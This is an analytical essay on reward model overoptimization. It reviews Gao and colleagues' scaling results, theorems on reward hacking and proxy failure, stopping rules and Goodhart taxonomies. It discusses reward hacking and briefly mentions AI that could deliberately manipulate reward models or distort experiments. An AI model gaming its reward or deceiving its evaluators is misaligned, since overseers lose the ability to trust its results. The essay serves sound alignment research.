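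The main finding about data was that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that threshold, more data helped all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. To check whether the problem was simply too little training, Gao and colleagues trained on 2,000 comparisons for four passes instead of one. The error on held-out comparisons fell only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, and the gold reward did not change. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the error to 0.655 and gave substantially better results. A team below the threshold would therefore gain more from collecting new comparisons than from training longer on the old ones.

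The exact threshold is less certain. Larger reward models did not cross it much earlier than small ones, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be peculiar to their set-up. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that held generally, developers could use a quick test of held-out error to choose between reward models before optimizing against any of them.

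Increasing the size of the language model had a surprisingly small effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same too. A stopping point found on a small model might therefore work for a larger one, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

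Many developers already used a KL penalty as a remedy for overoptimization. Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty strengths and plotted gold reward against divergence. The curves overlapped. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without a penalty, so the effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

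In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the penalty must therefore produce a different model from early stopping, one that scores higher on the proxy but not on the gold reward model. The reader also argued that the equivalence should fail for a very good proxy, because anything that raised the proxy reward would then raise the gold reward too. Gao and colleagues replied that the extra training steps under a penalty might be responsible. They had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but not with some other training settings, and were less confident in this result than in their others. The result is a reason for developers to compare a penalty with early stopping, but not to abandon the penalty.

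Their formula also gives an estimate of what a developer gains by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model partway through. Suppose the developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers d/k and earns

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the example, splitting the distance of 7.4 into two rounds raises the gold reward from 1.48 to about 2.5, and four rounds raise it to about 3.5.

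This derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues justify the second assumption by the way divergence grew during training, but they did not test repeated rounds. The formula must also fail when rounds become short enough, since it is wrong near the starting point. Otherwise, a developer could stop each of k rounds at its peak and reach k times the original maximum, for any k. The estimate supports replacing a reward model before optimising against it stops helping, but not replacing it endlessly, especially since each replacement requires new human judgements.

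The formulas might also reduce the number of those judgements. For best-of-n sampling, R/d = α − βd, which is a straight line in d. In the example, a developer who measured gains of 0.74 at n = 6 and 0.94 at n = 25 could draw that line and predict a peak near n = 147 without testing larger values of n. Neither the adage nor the taxonomy makes this kind of calculation possible. Gao and colleagues did not try it with human judges, who also give noisy preference rates instead of exact scores, so a real forecast would need more than two points.

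### What the experiments could not capture

Gao and colleagues could not find a good formula for the proxy reward, which is the quantity a developer can watch during training. For best-of-n sampling, a straight line in d looked right but fitted poorly because the measured scores curved slightly. For both methods, fits to the early data underestimated the proxy reward later on. Gao and colleagues could say only that it seemed to eventually grow roughly in proportion to d. This makes overoptimization hard to detect from the proxy reward, which keeps rising as the gold reward begins to fall.

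Training on more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow the amount of data as cleanly as they followed the number of parameters. A developer could therefore predict the benefit of a larger reward model more confidently than the benefit of more labels.

A deeper problem is that the gold reward is not what people want. In the riddle, the gold reward model scored the remark about potholes above the usual answer, "A sponge", so the experiment counted selecting the remark as an improvement. Replying to another reader, Gao and colleagues distinguished three gaps in real RLHF. A reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers, it captures its training comparisons imperfectly, and those comparisons may not reflect what people intend, for instance when an answer only looks good. They thought the third gap, which their experiment leaves out,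 plausibly contained most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal.

The gold reward model may also be too similar to the proxies trained to imitate it. Both use the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the gold reward will not reflect some failures that a person would notice, and real overoptimization could begin earlier than the curves imply.

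The human results from 2020 support the general pattern, but not the particular formulas or coefficients. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human preferences rise and then fall. They also found that best-of-n sampling and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, although PPO had moved the model further. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods also looked far more alike, although reinforcement learning lagged at first and later reached a higher peak.

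All the main experiments used one set of prompts and one family of models. Gao and colleagues mention similar-looking curves on WebGPT but do not analyse them. They expect that none of their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they advise caution in extending the curves to models that can.

### Why findings from old models might still hold

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues in his series *More Is Different for AI* that "well-chosen experiments on current systems can tell us a lot about future systems". He accepts that large models can acquire abilities abruptly and that some important failures will not exist in any current system. His argument is general, but it also answers a sceptic who might accept all these results and doubt that they matter for later systems.

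One of Steinhardt's examples is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. Researchers discovered these in 2013. The field then moved to models trained on huge general datasets, and later to models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Steinhardt still knew of no neural network that had escaped the problem, and the main partial remedy was still to train on adversarial examples.

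He also draws on biology, where scientists have had longer to find out which results last. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of researchers studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, although some biologists thought these were too simple to reveal much about complex organisms. Their work led to restriction enzymes, the foundation of genetic engineering. Later research on bacteria showed how genes regulate one another, and much of that applied to humans as well. Steinhardt argues that a finding carries over when the same mechanism operates in both cases, though people often recognize it only afterwards.

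Unlike AI researchers, however, biologists could already examine humans and other complex organisms, and knew roughly what they hoped to explain. Someone who had seen only bacteria might conclude that all intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two. Steinhardt also concedes that experiments would be unreliable on an AI that was much smarter than people and deliberately distorted the results. He would use experiments earlier, to avoid creating such a system, and thinks that safety will also need conceptual arguments.

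His argument supports some of Gao and colleagues' findings on overoptimization more than others. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and optimization moves the language model towards answers unlike those in the set. That mechanism does not depend on GPT-3, so we can reasonably expect a rise and fall in other systems that rely on learned rewards. The values of α and β depend on the models and data, so a developer would have to measure them again. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* teaches the general pattern, using the 2022 paper to explain training runs in which the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline. Researchers have also extended the question to newer training methods, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

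Gao and colleagues hoped that their data would help others build theoretical models of Goodhart's law for neural networks, and suspected "deeper theoretical reasons" behind the simple formulas. Soares used the example of Faraday and Maxwell to argue for clearer concepts, but it supports this hope equally well, since Maxwell worked from Faraday's experimental discoveries. With a theory that explained the two formulas, a developer could also predict which changes to a model or its training would make the formulas fail. The 2022 experiments cannot show this for changes they did not include.

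## The view that theorems show what no training run can

A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. With an experiment, a developer has to judge how far the results carry over to systems other than the ones trained. A valid proof also narrows the search for ways to avoid its conclusion, because each of them must make at least one assumption false. For example, if quality falls as the proxy reward rises, a developer knows that at least one assumption behind the earlier formula for the length bonus does not hold.

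The case for proof is strongest where training gives no warning of a sudden change. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point to earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In HalfCheetah, a widely studied simulation of a running robot, better optimization led to a cartwheeling movement that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Tests on weaker runs would have revealed neither change. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask what could happen whatever path an optimizer takes.

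Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a remedy may work in one study and fail under harder conditions. They hope that a clear mathematical account of how the failure happens will make it easier to find remedies that still work for systems far more capable than people.

But knowing that a proxy must eventually fail doesn't help a trainer decide when to stop unless the theorem also gives the size of the loss, how fast it grows or when it begins. The theorems differ a great deal in this respect.

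### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. The attributes draw on shared resources, so increasing one eventually requires decreasing another.

Their example is a recommendation system. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true reward is the sum of all four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four attributes may not add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer uses the sum of revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and the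 other two attributes at 7. Optimization then goes through these stages:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks when the four attributes are equal. The true reward falls by almost 2 points as the proxy reward gains its last 0.14 points.

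Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. The proof is short. If diversity, which the proxy omits, were still above its minimum, the system could raise the proxy reward by lowering diversity slightly and spending the freed resources on revenue, so optimization would not have finished. The argument works for any optimizer and for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes.

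The loss from driving an attribute to its minimum can be limited. In the example, it stops once diversity reaches zero, because pushing diversity lower would use up resources instead of freeing them. The second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. Roughly, for any chosen level of true reward, every large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes the true reward below any chosen level. If the condition doesn't hold, there is some incomplete proxy that an agent can optimize fully while the true reward keeps returning to a tolerable level. Under a few technical assumptions, the condition holds if each further unit of an attribute becomes less and less valuable relative to the resources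 it uses.

The proof assumes that the agent can run down the omitted attributes and that the proxy stays fixed, and each assumption suggests a remedy. If the agent must leave the omitted attributes as they are, the designer can choose a proxy for which every gain is also a true gain. If the designer can revise the proxy along the way, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the extra true reward per unit of resources. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement quality therefore start out seven times as sensitive as the other two. All four are equally sensitive at level 5, where the true reward peaks, so that is the right moment to change the proxy or stop.

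A trainer could hardly use this rule as it stands, because the table shows where the peak is only when the true reward is written out in full, which the designer was unable to do. In general, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that improvement is certain within some neighbourhood of the current state, but they don't show how large that neighbourhood is. They also assume that the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't obstruct changes to its proxy. Without the assumption about waste, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the agent off immediately. The result is a good reason to keep revising a proxy, but it doesn't specify when to revise it.

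One objection is that a proxy can be too simple even if it leaves nothing out. Cross and colleagues attribute this point to a 2026 review by Neth, who found the model insightful but too limited in the proxies it considers. Their paper gives a condition under which a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be catastrophic. By "catastrophic" they mean that human value falls to the worst available level as optimization becomes unlimited, whichever optimizer the agent uses.

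Their simplest result does contain a threshold. Suppose there are finitely many states of the world, people value each on a scale from 0 to 1, and training guarantees only that the agent disagrees with people about at most a certain fraction of the states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee as soon as the permitted fraction allows one mistake. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash once it optimizes hard enough. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a single mistake could still be enough to cause a crash.

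The test can be looser if people regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy would have to undervalue all of them and also overvalue the worst state. But the theorem shows only that a catastrophic proxy could pass, not that training is likely to produce one. If the agent's only mistake were valuing the second-best setting at 0.95, the loss from optimization would be only 0.2. A trainer who took the threshold literally would have to reject any proxy that might contain an error.

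### Rewards that disagree about some pair of policies

Skalse and colleagues made no assumption about attributes or resources. They compared any two reward functions by the value each gives to a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average total rewards that a policy earns under the two functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

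J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This definition holds a proxy to a much stricter standard than the ordinary sense of reward hacking does, because the proxy counts as hackable if any such pair of policies exists, whether or not training would lead from one to the other.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because the proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If it gives 1 for every room, the pair is unhackable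 when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The main theorem concerns larger sets of policies, which contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that results from changing its action probabilities slightly. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

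The reason is that a policy's value is a sum, over every situation and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps usually counting for less. These frequencies are called visit counts. Value is linear in them, so each reward has a single direction in which value rises fastest. Unless two rewards have the same direction, some small step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set of policies leaves room for that step. Limiting the set to policies that already score well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent this, because the smaller set still contains an open set.

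A small example shows how strict this is. Suppose a system can choose among three options:

| Option | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 3 |

The two rewards rank the options identically. But a system that chooses the first option 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on the proxy and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on the true reward. Always choosing the second option earns 1 on both. The mixture scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, which makes the pair hackable. The same is true of any mixture of the first and third options that chooses the third between 1/3 and 1/2 of the time.

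Yet full optimization of this proxy is harmless, since it leads to the third option, which is also the best. Best-of-n sampling is harmless too, because the option with the highest proxy reward in any batch is also the best one there. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also does no harm if it reaches its optimum, because it multiplies each option's starting probability by a factor that grows with the option's proxy reward. A weaker penalty therefore always shifts probability towards better options.

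So a hackable pair need not produce overoptimization under any of the methods developers commonly use. The definition better fits the decision of choosing between two finished models by their average proxy reward. A team choosing this way between a model that always gave the second option and one that gave the 60/40 mixture would choose the wrong one.

The definition also ignores how much true reward is lost. If the third option's proxy reward were 2.1 instead of 3, the pair would still be hackable, but the mixtures that show this choose the third option between 47.6% and 50% of the time and lose less than 0.05 of true reward. The only proxies that pass are rescaled copies of the true reward and those that give every option the same score. A developer therefore can't use the test to decide which of two imperfect reward models is better.

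Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts complicated behaviour that is very good but scores badly on the proxy, even if an optimizer is unlikely to find it, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring disagreements below some margin, or weighting them by how likely an optimizer is to meet them, and they stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice. But they also write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their own qualifications show that the second half of that sentence does not follow from the first. Their more cautious advice, to treat reward learning as a way of producing a policy and then validate the policy before deploying it, doesn't depend on that inference.

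Ruling out mixtures would avoid the problem in the example. This is possible with finite sets of policies, which are the subject of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem. As they stated it, any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently allows a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. For the three options without mixtures, rewards of 0, 1 and 1 give such a proxy. It treats the second and third options as equal but never reverses a preference. To prove the theorem, they gradually change the true reward into one that reverses some ranking. Two policies must tie before any ranking reverses, and the reward at that point is the proxy they need.

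*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, adds a condition missing from this theorem, which is that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. If there are only two policies, a proxy can rank them in only three ways. It can rank them as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, in reverse, which makes the two rewards hackable, or as equal, which makes it trivial. The same is true of a set containing two policies and an even mixture of them, because any reward that makes two of the three tie makes all three tie.

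The authors call this a minor oversight, which seems fair, since large sets of policies rarely lie on a line. The correction also shows a practical advantage of proof. Four years later, other researchers could find the step that failed, add the condition it needed and keep the rest of the argument.

### How a boundary turns improvement into loss

Hackability concerns what could happen on some path, while *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens on the path that optimizers usually take. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points form a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a policy that never acts at random. A reward is a direction in this space, so the angle between two rewards measures how much they differ. An angle of zero means they rank all policies the same way.

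Steepest-ascent training starts inside the solid and moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it turns and follows the face towards higher proxy reward. The true reward may fall along this new direction.

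A two-dimensional example shows this. Let the true reward be x and the proxy reward be x + y, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Training on the proxy starts at x = y = 0, and neither x + y/2 nor y can exceed 1. The path runs diagonally until it reaches the first limit at x = y = 2/3, then follows that limit to the corner at x = 1/2, y = 1. On the diagonal, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1.33 and the true reward rises from 0 to 0.67. Along the limit, the proxy reward rises further to 1.5 while the true reward falls to 0.5.

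This explains why the decline comes late and why a proxy at a smaller angle is less likely to cause one. Each wall turns the path further from the proxy's own direction, so proxy reward rises more slowly for the distance covered, and the true reward may start to fall at any turn. Gao and colleagues described the shape of the decline in language models but had no theory to explain it. Karwowski and colleagues give a theory, but prove it only for systems with finitely many states and actions.

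Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such declines are by running simulations in small artificial worlds. These included square grids up to 14 cells wide, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and worlds with up to 512 states and random rules for moving between them. In each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, and optimized each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

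Under Skalse and colleagues' theorem, almost any proxy made in this way must be hackable, because it would rank every policy correctly only by chance. Yet only 19.3% of the experiments showed such a decline. That share depends on which worlds and rewards the researchers sampled, so it is not an estimate for real training, but it does show that many proxies can meet the definition of hackability without causing a decline.

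The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. The developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × the length of the proxy's reward vector

Above that rate, no reward within the angle θ of the proxy is falling, but below it at least one would fall. On the flat map, that rate is sin(45°) × √2 = 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to the wall and 0.45 along it, so the rule stops training at the wall, where the true reward peaks.

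But a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't be sure that stopping there is right. The true reward might have been y, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, instead of x. Sliding along the wall would then have raised it from 0.67 to 1, so by stopping, the rule would have given up a third of the available reward. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

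The rule gives a threshold that a trainer could apply if θ is known. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from a sample of expensive expert judgements. The rule may offer no protection if the estimate is too low, and it stops training sooner than necessary if the estimate is too high. The visit counts are also an obstacle, because even in the small simulated worlds, the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states. This made computing the exact path infeasible, so the researchers used approximations. They recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding any decline is essential.

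### Capable agents and the information in a proxy

In Karwowski and colleagues' account, the world the agent acts in fixes the walls. Marklund and colleagues instead consider what happens as the agent learns more about its world and can bring about more unusual outcomes. They study objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them, and compare two kinds of ignorance.

An agent that knows nothing about its world or about what people want will achieve little, good or bad. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot might instead maximize an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained network that takes camera images as input. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest, which would probably be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe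 as performance below a threshold between those of the two robots, so by their definition the second robot's competence causes the catastrophe.

Their first theorem sets a minimum for how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold moves further above what an arbitrary reward would achieve. The factor 1/p arises because a single good outcome may be impossible in the agent's actual world, so the proxy must also identify alternatives.

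To illustrate with a reward model, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the level for an arbitrary reward is 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 36 times as many as in the summarization dataset that Stiennon and colleagues used. If p is one in a billion, they would have to make more than two billion.

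Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid's software, and describing a single outcome, including all future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. The proxy might then have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D reflects the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one completely. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. The terabyte estimate therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

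A more serious weakness is the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one reveals nothing about any other. Developers train reward models because judgements about some answers help predict judgements about others. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that the information required could remain just as large, but they show this for a special case in which an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If reachability varied within groups, a large group would usually contain at least one outcome the agent could reach, and the minimum information required would fall.

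Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capability. Instead of maximizing the proxy outright, the agent chooses its distribution over policies, P, to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

where P₀ is an uninformed starting distribution and λ is the optimization pressure. This has the same form as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some positive λ that beat the starting value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

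A little pressure helps if the proxy tends to score better policies higher. When λ is close to zero, the true reward changes by about λ times the covariance of proxy and true reward under the starting distribution, and for such a proxy that covariance is positive. Problems begin when greater pressure takes the agent to policies that were too rare at the start to affect the covariance.

The theorem supports the practice of limiting optimization, but it gives no value for λ. It also doesn't apply to every reward model a developer might have, since it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. Finding the limit for a particular reward model would still require measurement. The bound on information does contain a number, but nobody knows how to estimate p for a real deployment, and a proxy that contained enough bits could still be unsafe.

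### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

Like a proxy reward, a world model is an imperfect substitute that an agent can optimize. It is a learned prediction of what each action will lead to, which the agent can use to plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition to world models. A world model is exploitable if it predicts, for some pair of policies, that the one that is actually worse will do better.

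Skalse and colleagues' proof does not carry over to world models, because a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in a world model's probabilities. The new proof compares the directions of policy change that raise the value fastest under each of two descriptions of the task. If those directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one value and lower the other. If they agree throughout an open set, the two descriptions must rank all policies alike. The proof works whether the descriptions differ in their rewards or in their predictions, so Skalse and colleagues' first theorem follows as a special case. Their second theorem has no counterpart for world models, because even with the missing condition added, there are finite sets of policies that no choice of world models can rank in different ways.

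This is still a verdict of yes or no, and still almost always yes. The paper goes further by introducing a tolerance, ε. A world model is ε-exploitable only if there are two policies for which it is wrong by a wide margin: reality favours one of them by more than ε, while the model favours the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any situation and action, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Such a reversal is impossible if the agent's effective planning horizon, in steps, is no longer than

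H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps at an error of 1% and 101 steps at 0.01%. A simpler, slightly stricter rule, staying below √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 100 steps. Planning ten times as far ahead with the same tolerance requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The full formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because the paper constructs a pair of models that violates the tolerance at any longer horizon.

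Here a theorem does give a trainer a threshold and the size of the mistakes it rules out. The difficulty is that δ is the worst error anywhere, including in situations the agent has never encountered.

The same reasoning works for proxy rewards. If a reward model scores whole answers and its error never exceeds some amount e, then the proxy and the true reward cannot rank any two language models in opposite orders by more than e each. In the example with three options, the 60/40 mixture produces the largest such reversal, 0.2. If the third option's proxy reward is 2.1 instead of 3, the largest reversal shrinks to about 0.02. With a tolerance, the definition can therefore separate a poor proxy from a nearly correct one, which the original could not. But a developer would need a limit on the reward model's error for every possible answer, and comparisons between ordinary answers do not limit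 the error on the unusual answers that strong optimization tends to find.

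## Whether the four categories predicted the measured curves

Garrabrant's 2017 post contains a thought experiment close enough to best-of-n sampling to count as a prediction. The proxy U and the goal V are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, except that only points inside a circle around the average are possible. Someone draws k points and keeps the one with the highest U. At first, increasing k raises both U and V. As k grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the place on the circle's edge where U is greatest and V is only average.

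Garrabrant gave no numbers, but a worked case shows the effect. Suppose U and V have a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 before the cut-off, and the circle has a radius of 3. The average V at each level of U is then:

| U | Average V without the boundary | Average V with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.1 | 1.68 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| 2.8 | 2.24 | 0.85 |
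| 3.0 | 2.40 | 0 |

A point with U above 2.1 turns up about once in 130 draws, and one with U above 2.8 about once in 90,000. V therefore improves until k is around 100 and then slowly declines. The boundary causes this decline. Without it, selection still helps but fails to find the best point.

Five years later, Gao and colleagues measured the same shape in language models, with gold reward rising and then falling as n grew. Garrabrant had predicted that this could happen with a fixed proxy and no adversary, just from drawing more samples, but he had not predicted the formula, how its coefficients change with the size of the reward model, or where the peak falls. His model allows the peak to be almost anywhere. For example, if the radius is 4 instead of 3, V starts to fall at points that appear about once in 1,200 draws.

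The two accounts also differ about the end of the curve. In the thought experiment, V falls back to the average of all points, so unlimited selection is no better than a random draw. Gao and colleagues' parabola keeps falling, and they describe the loss in the limit as unbounded.

The taxonomy as a whole predicted less than this one example did. If gold reward had kept rising, but more slowly than proxy reward, the regressional category would have fitted that curve as well as the extremal category fits the fall. The 2017 post did not specify which category would dominate in a learned reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which an imperfect proxy can also produce an immediate decline, or a decline followed by an improvement.

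### Why noise alone cannot produce the fall

Gao and colleagues discuss their results in terms of the four categories and begin with the regressional kind, using the model behind the earlier formula for the length bonus. The proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent normal noise Z, and the expected gold reward rises with it along a straight line whose slope is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

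If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, a proxy score 2 above its mean predicts a gold reward 1 above its mean. If the noise has three times the variance, the same score predicts a gain of only 0.5.

For normal variables, the slope is the covariance of X with X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Because the noise Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance is Var(X) + Var(Z). More noise therefore flattens the line but never makes it slope downwards. Under best-of-n sampling, with both variances equal to 1, the average gold gain would be about 1.8 at n = 100 and 2.3 at n = 1,000, and would keep rising with n.

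The noise does not have to be normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n sampling never reduces the expected true reward if the noise is independent and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* contains a related generalization, that selecting for ever higher proxy reward raises the expected true reward without limit if the noise has thin enough tails and the true reward has no upper limit.

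Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they measured must come either from noise that breaks their assumptions or from another kind of Goodhart effect. This deduction is sound, and it rules out noise that fits their assumptions as the cause, which the category names alone could not do. But several explanations remain possible. For example, the noise could be heavy-tailed or depend on the true reward.

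Dependent noise is easiest to see when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. Taking the better of two answers then helps, because right answers usually win. In a very large sample, the highest score probably belongs to a wrong answer that the reward model has badly overrated. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the wrong answers catch up, if both sets of scores are normal:

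n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means are 1 apart, n* is about 260 when the standard deviations are 0.3 apart and about 3,000 when they are 0.25 apart. The formula estimates the turning point only roughly, but it derives that estimate from properties of the scores, which neither the taxonomy nor the fitted parabola does.

This case is hard to place among the four categories. It seems regressional because the proxy is only a noisy version of the goal, but it also seems extremal because the highest-scoring answers are of a different sort from ordinary ones. Garrabrant's remedy for regressional error is to keep taking the top score, which would be wrong here. Gui and colleagues show that if normally distributed noise is most variable among bad answers, enough selection can do worse than choosing at random.

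*Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves to this general kind of dependence, because the open reward models it tested seemed to have light tails. It acknowledges that OpenAI's reward models may have been different.

### What α and β can identify

Gao and colleagues instead expect that extremal failure is the main cause of the fall and accounts for most of β, the coefficient that brings the curve down. If they are right, the smooth decrease in β as reward models get larger means larger models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

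Their interpretation of α is less direct. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. They treat the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional failure, so α measures the gain that remains per unit of d. If the proxy's slope is 2 and α is 1, half the gain is missing from the start.

Gao and colleagues expect causal failure to look much the same in their experiments, so it would add to the same shortfall. They expect no adversarial failure, because their models were too weak for it. Two of the four categories therefore share one coefficient, a third corresponds to the other coefficient, and adversarial failure has none. Gao and colleagues proposed this correspondence after fitting the curves, so the good fit is not evidence for it.

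In the reinforcement learning formula, unlike the best-of-n one, the division between α and β also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The formula is R = d(α − β log d), and log 1 is zero, so α is the gold reward at a distance of 1. Measuring the KL divergence in bits instead of nats changes which policy lies at that distance. If α is 0.6, β is 0.2 and the proxy gains 1.2 per unit in nats, then half the proxy gain counts as real. In bits, the same curves give 53%. The amount of noise in a reward model can't depend on the unit, so α cannot measure it exactly.

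Another difficulty is that α changed with reward model size under best-of-n sampling but hardly at all under reinforcement learning. Noise in a reward model should not depend on the method used to optimize against it. The two results could still agree if the slope of the proxy reward changed to compensate, but Gao and colleagues were not confident enough in their proxy reward fits to determine whether it did.

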